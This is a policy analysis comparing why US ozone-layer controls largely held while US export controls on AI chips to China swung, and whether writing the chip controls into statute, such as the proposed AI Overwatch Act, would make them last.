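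| Value of an avoided death | Benefit per dollar of cost |
|---|---|
| The council's value | $100 |
| Half of it | $50 |
| A tenth | $10 |
| A hundredth | $1 |

The discount rate could matter as much. Most of the deaths would have come decades later, and economists usually give future benefits less weight. At a discount rate of 2 percent a year, a benefit of $100 in 60 years is worth about $30 today, but at 7 percent it is worth less than $2. According to the same law-journal article, experts have not agreed on how to compare costs and benefits across generations. A high discount rate combined with a low value for each death could make the costs of the extra 30 percent cut appear to exceed its benefits.

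Sceptics also questioned the science behind the estimates. *Doomsday Déjà vu*, written by Ben Lieberman and published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that the threat was far less serious than claimed and that the costs were substantial. But even if the council had overstated the benefits tenfold and the costs were three times as high as it thought, the freeze and first cut would still have returned more than $3 in benefits for each dollar of cost. EPA has since estimated that the treaty prevents about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. That estimate comes from models and reflects later, tighter limits, so it does not confirm the council's forecast, but it does not support the claim that the forecast was inflated either.

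### Was it worth acting alone?

International environmental agreements are often fragile because each country pays for its own cuts while everyone shares the benefits, so a government may hope to do nothing while others act. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the United States had little reason to leave CFC cuts to others, because it would have gained from cutting even if nobody else did.

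Barrett uses EPA estimates from the 1980s, in 1985 dollars, that the treaty's cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion. The United States would gain about $3.6 trillion if every country followed the treaty. If it made the same cuts alone, it would gain about $1.4 trillion, more than 60 times the cost.

These figures also show why letting others do the work would have been a bad bet. Suppose that all the other countries complied but the United States did not. It would save $21 billion and lose whatever its own cuts would have added to the $3.6 trillion. Staying out would pay only if that loss was less than 0.6 percent of the total:

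$21 billion ÷ $3,600 billion = 0.0058

The United States was one of the world's largest users of CFCs, so its cuts almost certainly added more than that.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who draws on Barrett in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, points out that no country could make significant progress on ozone alone, especially in the long run. This is compatible with Barrett's argument, because American cuts alone would have delayed the damage without preventing it, and the delay was worth their cost. Preventing the damage required a treaty that most large producers would join.

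Sunstein also compares American and British policy. As Peter Orszag and Terry Dinan summarise it, the United States supported ozone controls early but generally opposed binding limits on greenhouse gases, while Britain did the reverse. Sunstein attributes the difference to what each government expected to gain or lose at home. A general liking for environmental treaties would not easily explain either country's record, though two countries and two treaties are a small sample.

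Even when a policy serves the national interest, officials have to recognise this and win the argument for it. In 1987, several of Reagan's departments still wanted weak limits despite the council's memo. The case for keeping the controls became stronger once companies had converted their factories, since they could not recover the money they had spent if the controls were repealed.

### Which mechanisms stopped a reversal?

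Ranked by the evidence that each one stopped an actual attempt to weaken the controls, the mechanisms come out in this order:

1. The statutes, with courts to enforce them. The 1995 bills had to pass Congress and failed, and judges threw out EPA's suspension of HFC limits. When EPA loosened its equipment rules in 2026, it accepted that it could not change the supply cap in the AIM Act, the 2020 law on HFCs.
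2. The treaty's schedule. Congress delayed the end of methyl bromide only as far as the treaty allowed. Other members also trimmed the American request for exemptions, although US courts would not enforce their conditions.
3. The estimates of national benefit. They helped defeat the cabinet members who wanted a weaker treaty in 1987, but Reagan left no clear record of why he overruled them, and the senior officials who lobbied him may have mattered more.
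4. Industry's investment in substitutes. Companies had good reason to oppose repeal in 1995, but their influence on that outcome is hard to separate from the threat of a veto. The manufacturers' lawsuit over the 2026 rule is a more direct test, and the court has not yet ruled.
5. Trade limits and scientific reviews. Both probably encouraged the United States to accept tighter controls, but neither has clearly stopped an attempt to loosen them.
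6. The delay on withdrawal. No president has tried to leave the Montreal Protocol, and the same one-year notice did not keep the United States in the Paris Agreement.

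## Which differences explain why one set of controls held and the other swung?

The ozone controls mostly held while chip policy swung, and a combination of two differences fits this record better than any single one: whether officials could loosen a control without Congress, and whether the president's advisers agreed that they should. The reversals also did harm that later tightening can't undo, though the evidence for some of it is thin.

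### What research on lasting policies predicts

Eric Patashnik, a political scientist, studies what happens to reforms after they become law. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, he said that government programmes are most vulnerable in their first decade, when 4 to 5 percent of them change or end each year. At that rate, 34 to 40 percent would do so within ten years (1 − 0.96¹⁰ = 0.34 and 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40). He argues that policies last longer when companies or consumers make hard-to-reverse investments that depend on the policy continuing.

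Patashnik and Zelizer argue in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* that reforms start at a disadvantage when they take profits from a well-organised group to give the whole public a small benefit, because the group keeps fighting after the public loses interest. Chip controls fit that description, and so did the first limits on CFCs. Patashnik's claim that reforms are more likely to last once businesses have adapted to them would explain why the two fared differently. Manufacturers had redesigned their products around the CFC ban by the time Congress considered repealing it in 1995, whereas nobody had yet had to comply with the Diffusion Rule when the Commerce Department dropped it.

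Jordan and Moore (2022), in *The durability–flexibility dialectic*, studied European climate policy and separated a policy's goals from its instruments and their settings. Settings can change constantly in a durable policy, as when the European Union raised its target for cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 2030 from 40 to 55 percent without changing direction. But a policy is unlikely to be durable if the government significantly weakens its goals, especially within one electoral cycle. US chip policy fails this test because its goal changed twice in one presidential term. Between April and July 2025, officials went from denying China the H20 to trying to make Chinese developers dependent on American chips, and in November 2026 they moved partway back. The Montreal Protocol's goal also changed, but it was strengthened, from halving CFC use to ending it.

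The economics of credible commitment offers a third, testable claim, that people won't adapt to a policy if they expect the government to give way. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a government that doesn't want houses on a flood plain. If people build there anyway, the government's best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build, and the government ends up paying for flood protection it never wanted. A law against building would have produced a better result.

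DuPont's behaviour fits Kydland and Prescott's account of time inconsistency, since the company cut back its research on CFC substitutes when regulation looked unlikely. Time inconsistency can arise even when officials agree on their aims and never change them. In chip policy, officials also disagreed about the aims.

### Legal form

EPA's 2026 decisions on HFCs suggest that controls are harder to loosen when a statute requires them. The same agency, under the same president, loosened its limits on equipment but kept the national supply cap. Congress had ordered the cap but left the equipment limits to EPA's judgement. Industry support explains the difference less well, because many manufacturers wanted to keep both.

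Writing a control into law protects it only as far as the law's exceptions allow. The Clean Air Act set an end date for methyl bromide, but Congress postponed it, and American farmers then kept using the chemical under exemptions for more than a decade before use dwindled.

Two chip cases suggest that law alone doesn't explain the difference, because officials who have the discretion to reverse a control must also want to. BIS tightened its rules from October 2022 to January 2025 using the same broad powers that later let it loosen them. The bar on Blackwell sales to China has also lasted without special legal protection.

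The years when the US tightened its chip controls are weaker evidence of durability than they seem, because they all fell under President Biden. The most important test of a policy's durability is whether it lasts after the administration that adopted it leaves office.

### Mutual obligation

When countries share a limit, each has a reason to keep it, because breaking it may lead others to do the same. American policy on methyl bromide is consistent with this, because Congress postponed its own deadline to the treaty's date but no later. EPA's choices in 2026 are also consistent, because the Kigali Amendment covers the supply of HFCs but not the equipment that uses them.

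But Congress ordered the HFC cap nearly two years before the United States ratified Kigali, so the country could adopt a lasting limit without first being bound by a treaty. Lawmakers did know, however, that other countries were making similar cuts. The Blackwell bar is harder to explain this way, because it has lasted even though China has promised nothing in return.

A control aimed at one rival is vulnerable because the rival may offer something to have it lifted. Washington could suspend its blacklist rule on majority-owned companies as part of a truce with Beijing, but it could not have traded away an exemption from the ozone schedule, because that schedule belonged to all the treaty's members. This helps explain why officials treated some export controls as something to bargain with, though it explains the H200 decision less well.

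### Gains and losses for companies

CFCs made up about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, and licensed sales to China made up about 2 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026. Nvidia stood to lose more than its figure suggests, because the controls and Beijing's import limits had already reduced its sales to China.

The bigger difference was what the companies could sell instead. DuPont could profit from a stricter limit by selling substitutes, which helped the treaty succeed because every customer that switched stopped using CFCs. Nvidia's substitutes for its restricted chips, such as the H800 and H20, gave Chinese developers much of the computing power that the controls were meant to deny them. Nvidia could keep its Chinese customers only by working around the controls or getting them changed.

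Other American companies stood to gain from limits on Nvidia's sales. Microsoft and Amazon supported the failed GAIN AI Act, which would have put American buyers first, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill*. They wanted chips sooner, so their support for limits would probably weaken if chips became plentiful.

Company interests explain well why methyl bromide exemptions fell as growers found substitutes. They don't explain why BIS tightened chip rules for more than two years at Nvidia's expense, why Nvidia failed to win Blackwell sales, or why EPA in 2026 loosened limits that equipment makers had spent money to meet. Industry pressure can help protect or undo a control, but it did not decide the outcome in the chip and EPA cases.

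### Shared benefits and staying ahead

Ozone protection benefits everyone, and cutting CFCs would have been worthwhile for the United States even if no other country had acted. The benefit of withholding a chip from China depends on what else Chinese companies can buy and how far ahead American companies are. Both change every year, so officials regularly have reason to reconsider the controls.

This difference is a poor predictor of which controls will hold. Reducing HFC emissions and phasing out methyl bromide both have shared benefits, yet US officials loosened limits on HFC equipment and sought large exemptions for methyl bromide. Chip controls tightened for more than two years although their benefit was relative from the start. The wish to stay ahead was also a reason to keep Blackwell from China. The difference is more useful for explaining why Trump's advisers could agree to withhold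 the newest chips but not the generation behind them.

### One president's habits

All the loosening of US limits on AI chips took place under Donald Trump, who had traded away the ban on ZTE in his first term. He also tightens controls for effect. He often threatens Beijing over technology or takes action against it before meeting its leaders, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), and the November 2026 rule came out as he left for China. Another Republican president might have chosen differently. In January 2026 the Republican-controlled House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to tighten chip licensing, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

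But Trump also signed the law that capped HFCs, and his administration has kept that cap. He has refused to license Blackwell for China despite his interest in selling a weaker version. The methyl bromide exemptions began under George W. Bush. Trump's habits probably made chip policy swing more often, but mainly where the law left him free to act and his advisers were divided.

Only two presidents have run the AI chip controls, too few to separate Trump's influence from the law's with any confidence. A third president with the same powers would provide a much better test.

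### An explanation that combines two differences

The table shows how far two conditions, legal freedom and support within the government, account for what happened.

| Control | Could officials loosen it without Congress? | Did the administration want to? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFC limits that EPA suspended in 2018 | Only after consulting the public | Yes | Court struck down the suspension |
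| HFC supply cap, 2026 | No | Unclear | Kept |
| HFC equipment limits, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Loosened |
| Methyl bromide from 2005 | Partly, through exemptions | Yes, while growers lacked substitutes | Large exemptions, then a decline |
| Chip rules, 2022 to January 2025 | Yes | No | Tightened |
| H20 and H200 | Yes | Advisers divided, Trump persuaded | Loosened |
| Blackwell | Yes | Trump was open to it, senior advisers were not | Kept |

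The pattern fits neatly partly because it was identified after the events. Once an administration has loosened a control, it is easy to conclude that it wanted to, and seven cases are a small sample. The judgement is safest for Blackwell, where Trump's interest and his advisers' opposition were both known before the outcome.

The explanation implies that Blackwell sales will become more likely if Trump's senior advisers start to disagree about them. It would fail if they stayed united against a sale and he approved one anyway. It would also be doubtful if an administration set aside the HFC cap on its own authority and the courts allowed it.

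### Objections to the comparison

Chip technology advances so quickly that an export limit has to move with it. A fixed limit would become stricter every year relative to what American companies can buy, and might eventually cover ordinary products. On this view, approving the H200 for export was a routine update to the limit.

The numbers don't support that reading. Between the H200's generation and Blackwell, the total processing performance (TPP) of Nvidia's leading chip rose from 15,832 to 36,000, or about 2.3 times. If the strongest chip available to China had kept pace, its TPP would have risen from the H20's 2,368 to about 5,400:

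2,368 × (36,000 ÷ 15,832) = 5,385

The H200 has almost three times that. Officials therefore loosened the limit far more than technological progress required. They could also have announced in advance how the limit would change. As the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains, a rule can prescribe different responses to different circumstances, as long as it sets them out beforehand. BIS could have tied the limit to a fixed share of the leading chip's performance, for example, but the H200 rule gave no such formula for future chips.

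The two sets of controls already differed within their first four years, so the contrast doesn't depend only on comparing two years of chip decisions with four decades of ozone policy. Chip controls began in October 2022, and within four years the US government had approved a chip 6.7 times as powerful as the one it had previously tried to block. Within four years of signing the Montreal Protocol, its members had replaced a 50 percent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out.

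That comparison has limits. The largest American retreat from an ozone deadline, on methyl bromide, came more than ten years after the treaty, so a good start did not guarantee steady progress. Chip policy could also become more stable despite its bad start.

The Montreal Protocol is an unusually successful case. Sprinz and Tørstad (2026), in *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy*, call ozone regulation a possible partial exception among long-term environmental policies, since the treaties on climate, biodiversity and desertification have not solved the problems they address. Patashnik warns that people think programmes last forever because they remember the ones that survived. The comparison can therefore show how a control might last, but not that chip controls have done worse than a typical policy.

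The hardest objection to answer is that rivals accepted the same limits under the ozone treaty, whereas the US uses chip controls to keep China behind. China had reasons to help make the treaty work, including money for substitutes and protection from ultraviolet radiation. It has strong reasons to make chip controls fail, and no version of the Protocol's consensus procedure would change that.

But several of the safeguards that protected the ozone controls didn't need a rival's consent. Congress can set a schedule, courts can enforce it and officials can review it at fixed intervals, all without China's agreement. Cooperation among the countries that make chips and chipmaking machinery would need agreement only from US allies. The objection is a good reason to reject the treaty as a complete model, but the American laws that supported it are still relevant.

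### Stockpiling

Buyers who expect a cutoff have a reason to stock up. Before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, the United States decided each year whether to renew its low tariffs on Chinese goods. *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty* (Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian, 2019) found that trade rose significantly when a tariff increase seemed possible and fell once the low tariffs were renewed. Businesses were buying early to avoid an increase that might not happen.

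Something similar can happen with environmental rules. Sprinz and Tørstad describe the "Green Paradox", in which fossil fuel companies extract more now because they expect stricter limits later. In the research they review, the effect is often weaker in practice, partly because companies can't expand output quickly. AI chips also take time to make, so a shortage should limit stockpiling in the same way.

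There is little direct evidence that American chip policy caused hoarding. Chinese customers bought large numbers of H20s before the April 2025 halt, but they may have wanted to use them. H200s are reportedly stockpiled in Hong Kong, but they are there because of Beijing's import limits. Showing that American policy caused hoarding would require data on how many chips buyers kept unused, or on how orders changed before each expected decision.

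Nvidia's losses are easier to measure. After its multibillion-dollar charge for the H20 halt, it took a further $0.4 billion charge for excess H200 stock and purchase commitments in the first half of its 2027 financial year, according to Financiarul's *SUA au emis regula care cere licență pentru unele cipuri Nvidia*. The company therefore lost money both when Washington blocked the H20 and after it approved the H200, though the later loss was partly due to Beijing's import policy.

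### Domestic suppliers

The dependence theory works only if Chinese companies trust American supply. They might not, by Kydland and Prescott's reasoning, because they can see before ordering that relying on Nvidia gives Washington leverage over them.

Suppose a company can pay $50 million extra for Chinese chips, or buy American ones and risk a $300 million loss if supplies stop. The Chinese chips are the cheaper choice on average if the chance of a cutoff is greater than one in six:

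$50 million ÷ $300 million = 0.17

A sudden halt like that of April 2025 probably raises buyers' estimate of that chance.

Policy uncertainty alone can have a large effect on trade. China's entry into the World Trade Organization reduced the threat that the United States would start a trade war. *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare* (Handley and Limão, 2017) estimates that this reduction accounts for over a third of the growth in China's exports to the United States between 2000 and 2005, and that it benefited American consumers as much as a permanent 13-percentage-point tariff cut would have. The paper models companies deciding whether to invest in exporting, which is only roughly similar to a developer deciding whose chips to write software for.

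Steady controls also push buyers towards domestic chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese companies intensified their development of AI chips after the first restrictions in 2022, well before the reversals began. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls the benefit to Huawei the strongest argument against tighter limits. Reversals are therefore only one cause of China's shift, and no available figure separates their effect from that of the controls. Reversals may still serve Washington less well than steady controls or steady access would, because China gets some of the chips and keeps its reason to replace them.

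### Allies and companies

An ally that matches an American limit gives up sales on the assumption that the limit will last. Eastland reports that ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. If the Netherlands blocked those sales and Washington then changed course, ASML would have lost customers for little benefit.

Congress is considering the Match Act, which would require allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The bill suggests that its sponsors don't expect allies to go far enough voluntarily, but it does not show that American reversals made allies hesitate, since the lost revenue would be reason enough. Stronger evidence would be a government that refused to match a US rule because it expected Washington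 to abandon the rule.

Unpredictable policy can also make trying to influence the next rule look like a better investment than adapting to the current one. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), a legal briefing from the week that BIS put its H200 policy into the regulations, said that US policy on advanced AI sales to China "remains in flux". Senator Jim Banks put Nvidia's spending against the GAIN AI Act at $5 million, which is about 0.2 percent of what the company earned from licensed sales to China in one quarter of 2026.

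Low cost does not prove that uncertainty caused the lobbying. Companies lobby against stable laws too, and Nvidia also adapted to the controls by designing the H20. Still, a policy that lasts eventually becomes harder to overturn. Jordan and Moore's *Durable by Design?* quotes the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's observation that industries dependent on a law become "the fighting legions behind the policy", while the losers adapt, run out of means to fight, or go out of business.

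The clearest example of a reversal hurting companies that adapted comes from the ozone side. In 2026, EPA postponed HFC limits that American makers of refrigeration equipment had already spent heavily to meet. Those companies will have good reason to wait and see whether EPA keeps its next deadline.

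## Would writing chip controls into statute make them last?

A statute would probably keep the strongest AI chips from Chinese buyers for longer than a BIS rule would, because officials could not lift the ban on their own for at least the first year or two. It would do less to prevent sales of older chips such as the H200. By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to put three chip bills into the annual defence bill, but they had not released the final text and neither house had voted on it.

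Congress has used defence bills to take charge of technology exports before, with fast computers in 1997 and commercial satellites in 1998. It let presidents keep raising the computer limits, but it kept the satellite limits for years after they began to hurt American companies.

### Fast computers: notice without a veto

In the 1990s, the US government controlled computer exports by speed, measured in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), a forerunner of total processing performance (TPP). By 1994, the Clinton administration had raised the threshold for a supercomputer from 195 MTOPS to 1,500. From 1996, it sorted countries into four tiers, with China in the third alongside Russia, India and Pakistan. Civilian buyers in that tier could get machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, and military buyers up to 2,000.

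Congress tightened controls on computer exports after the American company Silicon Graphics sold computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence. Under the defence act of November 1997, exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before sending any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. If an agency objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The president could raise the 2,000 MTOPS threshold only after sending Congress a justification and waiting 180 days. Congress could use that time to pass a law against the change, but it had no special power to block it.

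The licence threshold for civilian buyers in third-tier countries then rose five times:

| Announced | President | Threshold (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | Clinton | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | Clinton | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | Clinton | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | Clinton | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | Clinton | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | George W. Bush | 190,000 |

That is a 27-fold increase in just over six years. Congress blocked none of it, and in 2000 it cut the waiting period to 60 days.

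There were good reasons for raising the limits, since a control that covers office computers is hard to defend. In 1999, Apple's new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, was fast enough to fall under the export rules, and the company advertised it with a film of tanks surrounding the machine.

GAO, Congress's audit agency, found in *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High-Performance Computer Controls* (2002) that Bush's report to Congress did not fully address what the 1997 act required, including how foreign militaries might use the newly unrestricted computers. The MTOPS measure was also outdated. GAO had concluded in *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) that a buyer could link many permitted computers to do the work of a restricted one. BIS replaced MTOPS with another measure in 2006, and later administrations kept raising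 the limits.

The 1997 act delayed some changes by a few months and required presidents to give their reasons in writing, but it did not stop them from raising the limit, even when those reasons were weak.

### Satellites: a ban that outlived its case

In February 1996, a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite made by the American company Loral crashed just after launch. Loral and another satellite maker, Hughes, helped investigate Chinese launch failures, and critics said their advice could also improve China's missiles. Later that year, President Clinton moved commercial satellites from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's more lenient controls. Congress moved them back in the defence act of October 1998.

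The State Department's rules applied to sales everywhere, including to NATO allies, and a single American part could bring a European satellite under them. European manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American components. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman who voted for the 1998 measure, now thinks it was a mistake. He argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that it gave competitors a reason to build a supply chain without the United States.

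There is substantial evidence that the change hurt American satellite makers, but its effect is hard to separate from other causes. Industry figures show the American share of world satellite-manufacturing revenue falling from about three-fifths before the change to about two-fifths in the following decade. A Commerce Department survey published in 2014 put the industry's lost sales at roughly $1 billion to $2 billion between 2009 and 2012. But demand for satellites slumped after the telecoms crash of the early 2000s, and European makers were improving anyway. The survey may also overstate the losses, because the companies answering it had a reason to blame export controls.

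In 2012, the Defense and State Departments reported that many commercial satellites and parts could safely return to Commerce Department control. Congress allowed this in the defence act that President Obama signed in January 2013, and most of the transfer took effect in 2014. The bans on sending satellites to China and launching them there remained.

Tiahrt uses this history to argue against the chip bills, but how it ended weakens his case. Congress dropped the restrictions on friendly countries, which had done much of the commercial damage, and kept the ban that was the law's purpose. AI Overwatch, the chip bill closest to the 1998 law, mainly requires licences for sales to China and a few other adversaries, so it would give a French buyer no new reason to avoid American chips. The other two bills do affect allies and their companies, so the comparison fits them better.

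Tiahrt's argument about Chinese competition is stronger. He reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. That earlier figure is higher than the US Commerce Department's estimate of 200,000 for all of 2025, so the two probably measure different things. Still, if Huawei's output is growing that fast, a ban that makes sense in 2026 could mostly benefit Huawei by 2030, and the satellite case suggests that Congress might take a decade to respond.

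### The bill that failed in 2025

The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers seeking an export licence to submit a "Certification of Priority for United States Customers", rather than imposing a ban, according to Mondaq. The Senate passed it as part of the defence bill by 77 votes to 20, as Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reports. Nvidia and the White House then got it removed while the two houses were reconciling their versions of the bill.

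Part of the idea survived in BIS's January 2026 rule on the H200, which required exporters to certify that sales to China would not delay American orders. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) claims this as a success for the bill. But BIS can remove the requirement from its rule, which is presumably why Banks went back to Congress.

### What changed in 2026

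The three new bills predate the scandal over Jensen Huang. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of all three by July, when senators added them to their draft of the defence bill. GAIN AI had advanced at least as far the year before.

The scandal mattered at the stage where the GAIN AI Act had failed. In November, House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a growing consensus for restrictions and Senate Majority Leader John Thune called new limits highly probable, according to The Business Times. Most of their fellow Republicans had kept quiet about the H200 a year earlier. Even Nvidia signalled that it was open to export limits, The Standard reports.

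The midterm elections had the same effect. Democrats won both houses and take over in January, so Republican leaders had a reason to settle the terms while they still controlled Congress. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, had already promised to work for the chip provisions. The two events came within days of each other, so it is hard to tell which changed more votes.

On 3 December, the bills still needed approval from one lawmaker, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott. He gave it shortly before opening a televised hearing with Huang, Eastland reports.

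Trump had not endorsed the bills by early November, though The Korea Times reports that the White House added provisions on Chinese use of overseas data centres to AI Overwatch. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argues that Trump will have to sign the defence bill almost whatever it contains, because he wants more military spending and money for the war in Iran. That is likely but not certain, since Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, though Congress overrode him.

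### What AI Overwatch would restrict

The most detailed guide to the bill is the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version that Brian Mast, the bill's House sponsor, offered as an amendment in June, though the final text may differ. Under Mast's version, BIS would have to refuse every licence for "restricted" chips going to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba, or to companies based there. It could license weaker "covered" chips after notifying Congress.

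A chip is restricted if its TPP is 21,000 or more, the limit in BIS's January rule. It is also restricted if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density, or TPP per square millimetre of silicon, is at least 21. For chips that first went on sale after 1 January 2026, the ban starts much lower, at a TPP of 4,800, or less for denser chips. Nvidia's products would fall out like this:

| Chip | Why it falls there | Treatment |
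|---|---|---|
| B200 | TPP of 36,000 | Banned |
| A weaker Blackwell made for China | New, with a TPP of about 18,000 | Banned |
| H200 | TPP of 15,832, density of about 19 | Licence after notice to Congress |
| H20 | Low TPP, but memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second | Licence after notice to Congress |

Nvidia has repeatedly designed new chips to fit just under a limit. The date test makes this far less rewarding because it lowers the limit for new products. It would also have ruled out the scaled-down Blackwell chip that Trump considered letting Nvidia sell in 2025.

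A new chip like the H20 could still get a licence because the ban depends on processing power and density. Its memory bandwidth would make it a covered chip, but not a banned one. The bill therefore has a milder form of the older rules' weakness on chips that are good at running models.

Both categories also exclude chips that are "not designed or marketed for use in a data center". This keeps the controls from catching gaming and office products as computers improve, which is sensible after the Power Mac. But how a company markets a chip is a weak basis for a security control. Chinese internet companies ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards in 2026, presumably for data centers.

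### Permanent, or 18 months?

Accounts of the ban's length conflict, partly because the bill kept changing:

| Version | Ban on the strongest chips | Congress's role in other sales |
|---|---|---|
| House committee, January 2026 | At least two years | Review modelled on arms sales |
| Senate bill, April 2026 | No end date | 30 days' notice |
| Mast's amendment, June 2026 | No end date | 30 days' notice and a possible vote to block |
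| Senate defence bill, July 2026 | 18 months | Commerce must certify that sales meet conditions |

The two-year figure comes from Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026), and the April text is the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). Senators shortened the ban from two years to 18 months in July, according to a news report reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks as *Tech* (2026). By December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described an updated bill that would ban the sales permanently. Three days later, Eastland described the ban as lasting "at least 18 months".

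Both descriptions could be accurate. The ban in the April and June texts never expires, but BIS may change the definition of a restricted chip 24 months after the Commerce Department sends Congress the American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy. Someone could fairly call that a permanent ban, or a ban of at least two years. If negotiators cut the 24 months to 18 and kept the rest, that would explain the December reports. The other possibility is that the ban expires. Banks's office said in July that the bill "extends it for 18 months", which sounds more like an expiry date.

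If the ban itself expires, Congress has to act to keep it, and opponents only have to wait. If only the definition becomes adjustable, the ban continues as written until officials change the definition. To do that, they would have to find that the change does no harm to national security, consult two committees, update the strategy and win a majority vote in an interdepartmental committee. That is more than BIS has to do now, but everyone who votes on that committee serves the president.

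The six-month difference could also determine which president decides whether to loosen the definition. Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029. With a 24-month wait, any strategy submitted after 20 January 2027 would leave the decision to his successor. With an 18-month wait, the department could submit a strategy as late as 20 July 2027 and still give Trump the chance to decide.

BIS would also have to refuse licences for covered chips, including the H200, until 14 days after the department submits the strategy document. The June text sets no deadline for the strategy, so the department could write it quickly and end the freeze within weeks if it wanted H200s sold, or take longer if it opposed sales.

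The same text would cancel existing licences on the day it became law, including any still in force for the roughly 880,000 chips approved by May 2026. It would also require a licence for transfers within China, and it counts Hong Kong as part of China. On its face, the H200s reportedly stuck in Hong Kong would need a new US licence to go to mainland buyers, even if Beijing let them in. Washington would have trouble enforcing this on chips that have already left the United States.

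### A veto that the president can veto

For covered chips, BIS would have to send two committees each proposed licence at least 30 days before approving it, or 60 days if it did so between 10 July and 7 September. Each notice would name the buyer, the chip and the quantity. Officials would also certify, among other things, that the government has no information that the buyer supports China's military, intelligence or surveillance, directly or indirectly. Officials would find this awkward to certify for Tencent or Alibaba, which are both on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

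Under Mast's text, Congress could block the licence by enacting a joint resolution within the 30 days. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, compares this to the review Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. The comparison is accurate, but Congress has never blocked a proposed arms sale with such a resolution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales: Congressional Review Process*.

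A president can veto a joint resolution blocking an arms sale, and a president who has proposed a sale usually wants it to go ahead. The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 originally let the two houses stop a sale without his signature. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot use vetoes of that kind, so Congress switched to joint resolutions. In 1986, Reagan vetoed one against a missile sale to Saudi Arabia, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him. Trump vetoed three resolutions against arms sales to the Gulf in 2019, and Congress did not override any of the vetoes.

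The chip version would be even harder to use. A president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. If he took all of them, both houses would have to pass the resolution within about 18 days of receiving the notice for him to act within the 30 days, which would then run out before they could override a veto. The June text also has no fast-track procedure to force a vote. Congress could pass an ordinary law afterwards, but by then the chips might have shipped.

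The April Senate bill left out the resolution and only required BIS to wait, much like the 1997 computer law. Dropping the resolution would matter less than it seems, because most of the benefit would come from the notice. Congress learned only six months later how many chips the Commerce Department had approved for China. With a month's warning, members could hold hearings and embarrass officials before a sale. In 2026, embarrassing officials influenced chip policy more than any of Congress's formal powers did.

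### What a statute can't force

Mast's text has no presidential waiver, so officials could not approve a Blackwell sale without breaking the law or changing the definition. It is less clear whether anyone could sue them, because the bill would become part of ECRA, which shields BIS from most lawsuits. Dong's argument for an exception where the statute is clear would apply quite well to an order to "deny all licenses" but poorly to the certifications, since judges rarely second-guess an official's view of national security.

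A licensing law doesn't make the government pursue smugglers, and the TikTok case shows that a president can leave a statute unenforced. Congress passed a law in 2024 that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold the American business, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. Three days later, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he kept extending the order for about a year. He could do the same with a chip law, though companies that shipped without a licence would risk prosecution under a later administration.

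The Chip Security Act addresses smuggling more directly. It would have the Commerce Department require tracking of the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad, and companies would have to report suspected diversion. The Semiconductor Industry Association has called such mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia weakened that objection on 30 November, when it announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking software for government audits. Software that a customer runs is easier to defeat than a feature of the chip, so the Act's effectiveness would depend heavily on which tracking methods the department accepts.

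If the department sets a demanding standard, chipmakers will have to pay to meet it, and they may then want their competitors to face the same cost. That is roughly how DuPont came to favour limits on CFCs. Companies would have little reason to defend a weak standard.

The Match Act covers the machinery for making chips. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, then impose US controls on foreign companies' sales if the talks failed. Negotiators have already softened it. Eastland reports that companies such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas an earlier draft would have banned the work. This change would restore the licensing discretion that the sponsors set out to limit.

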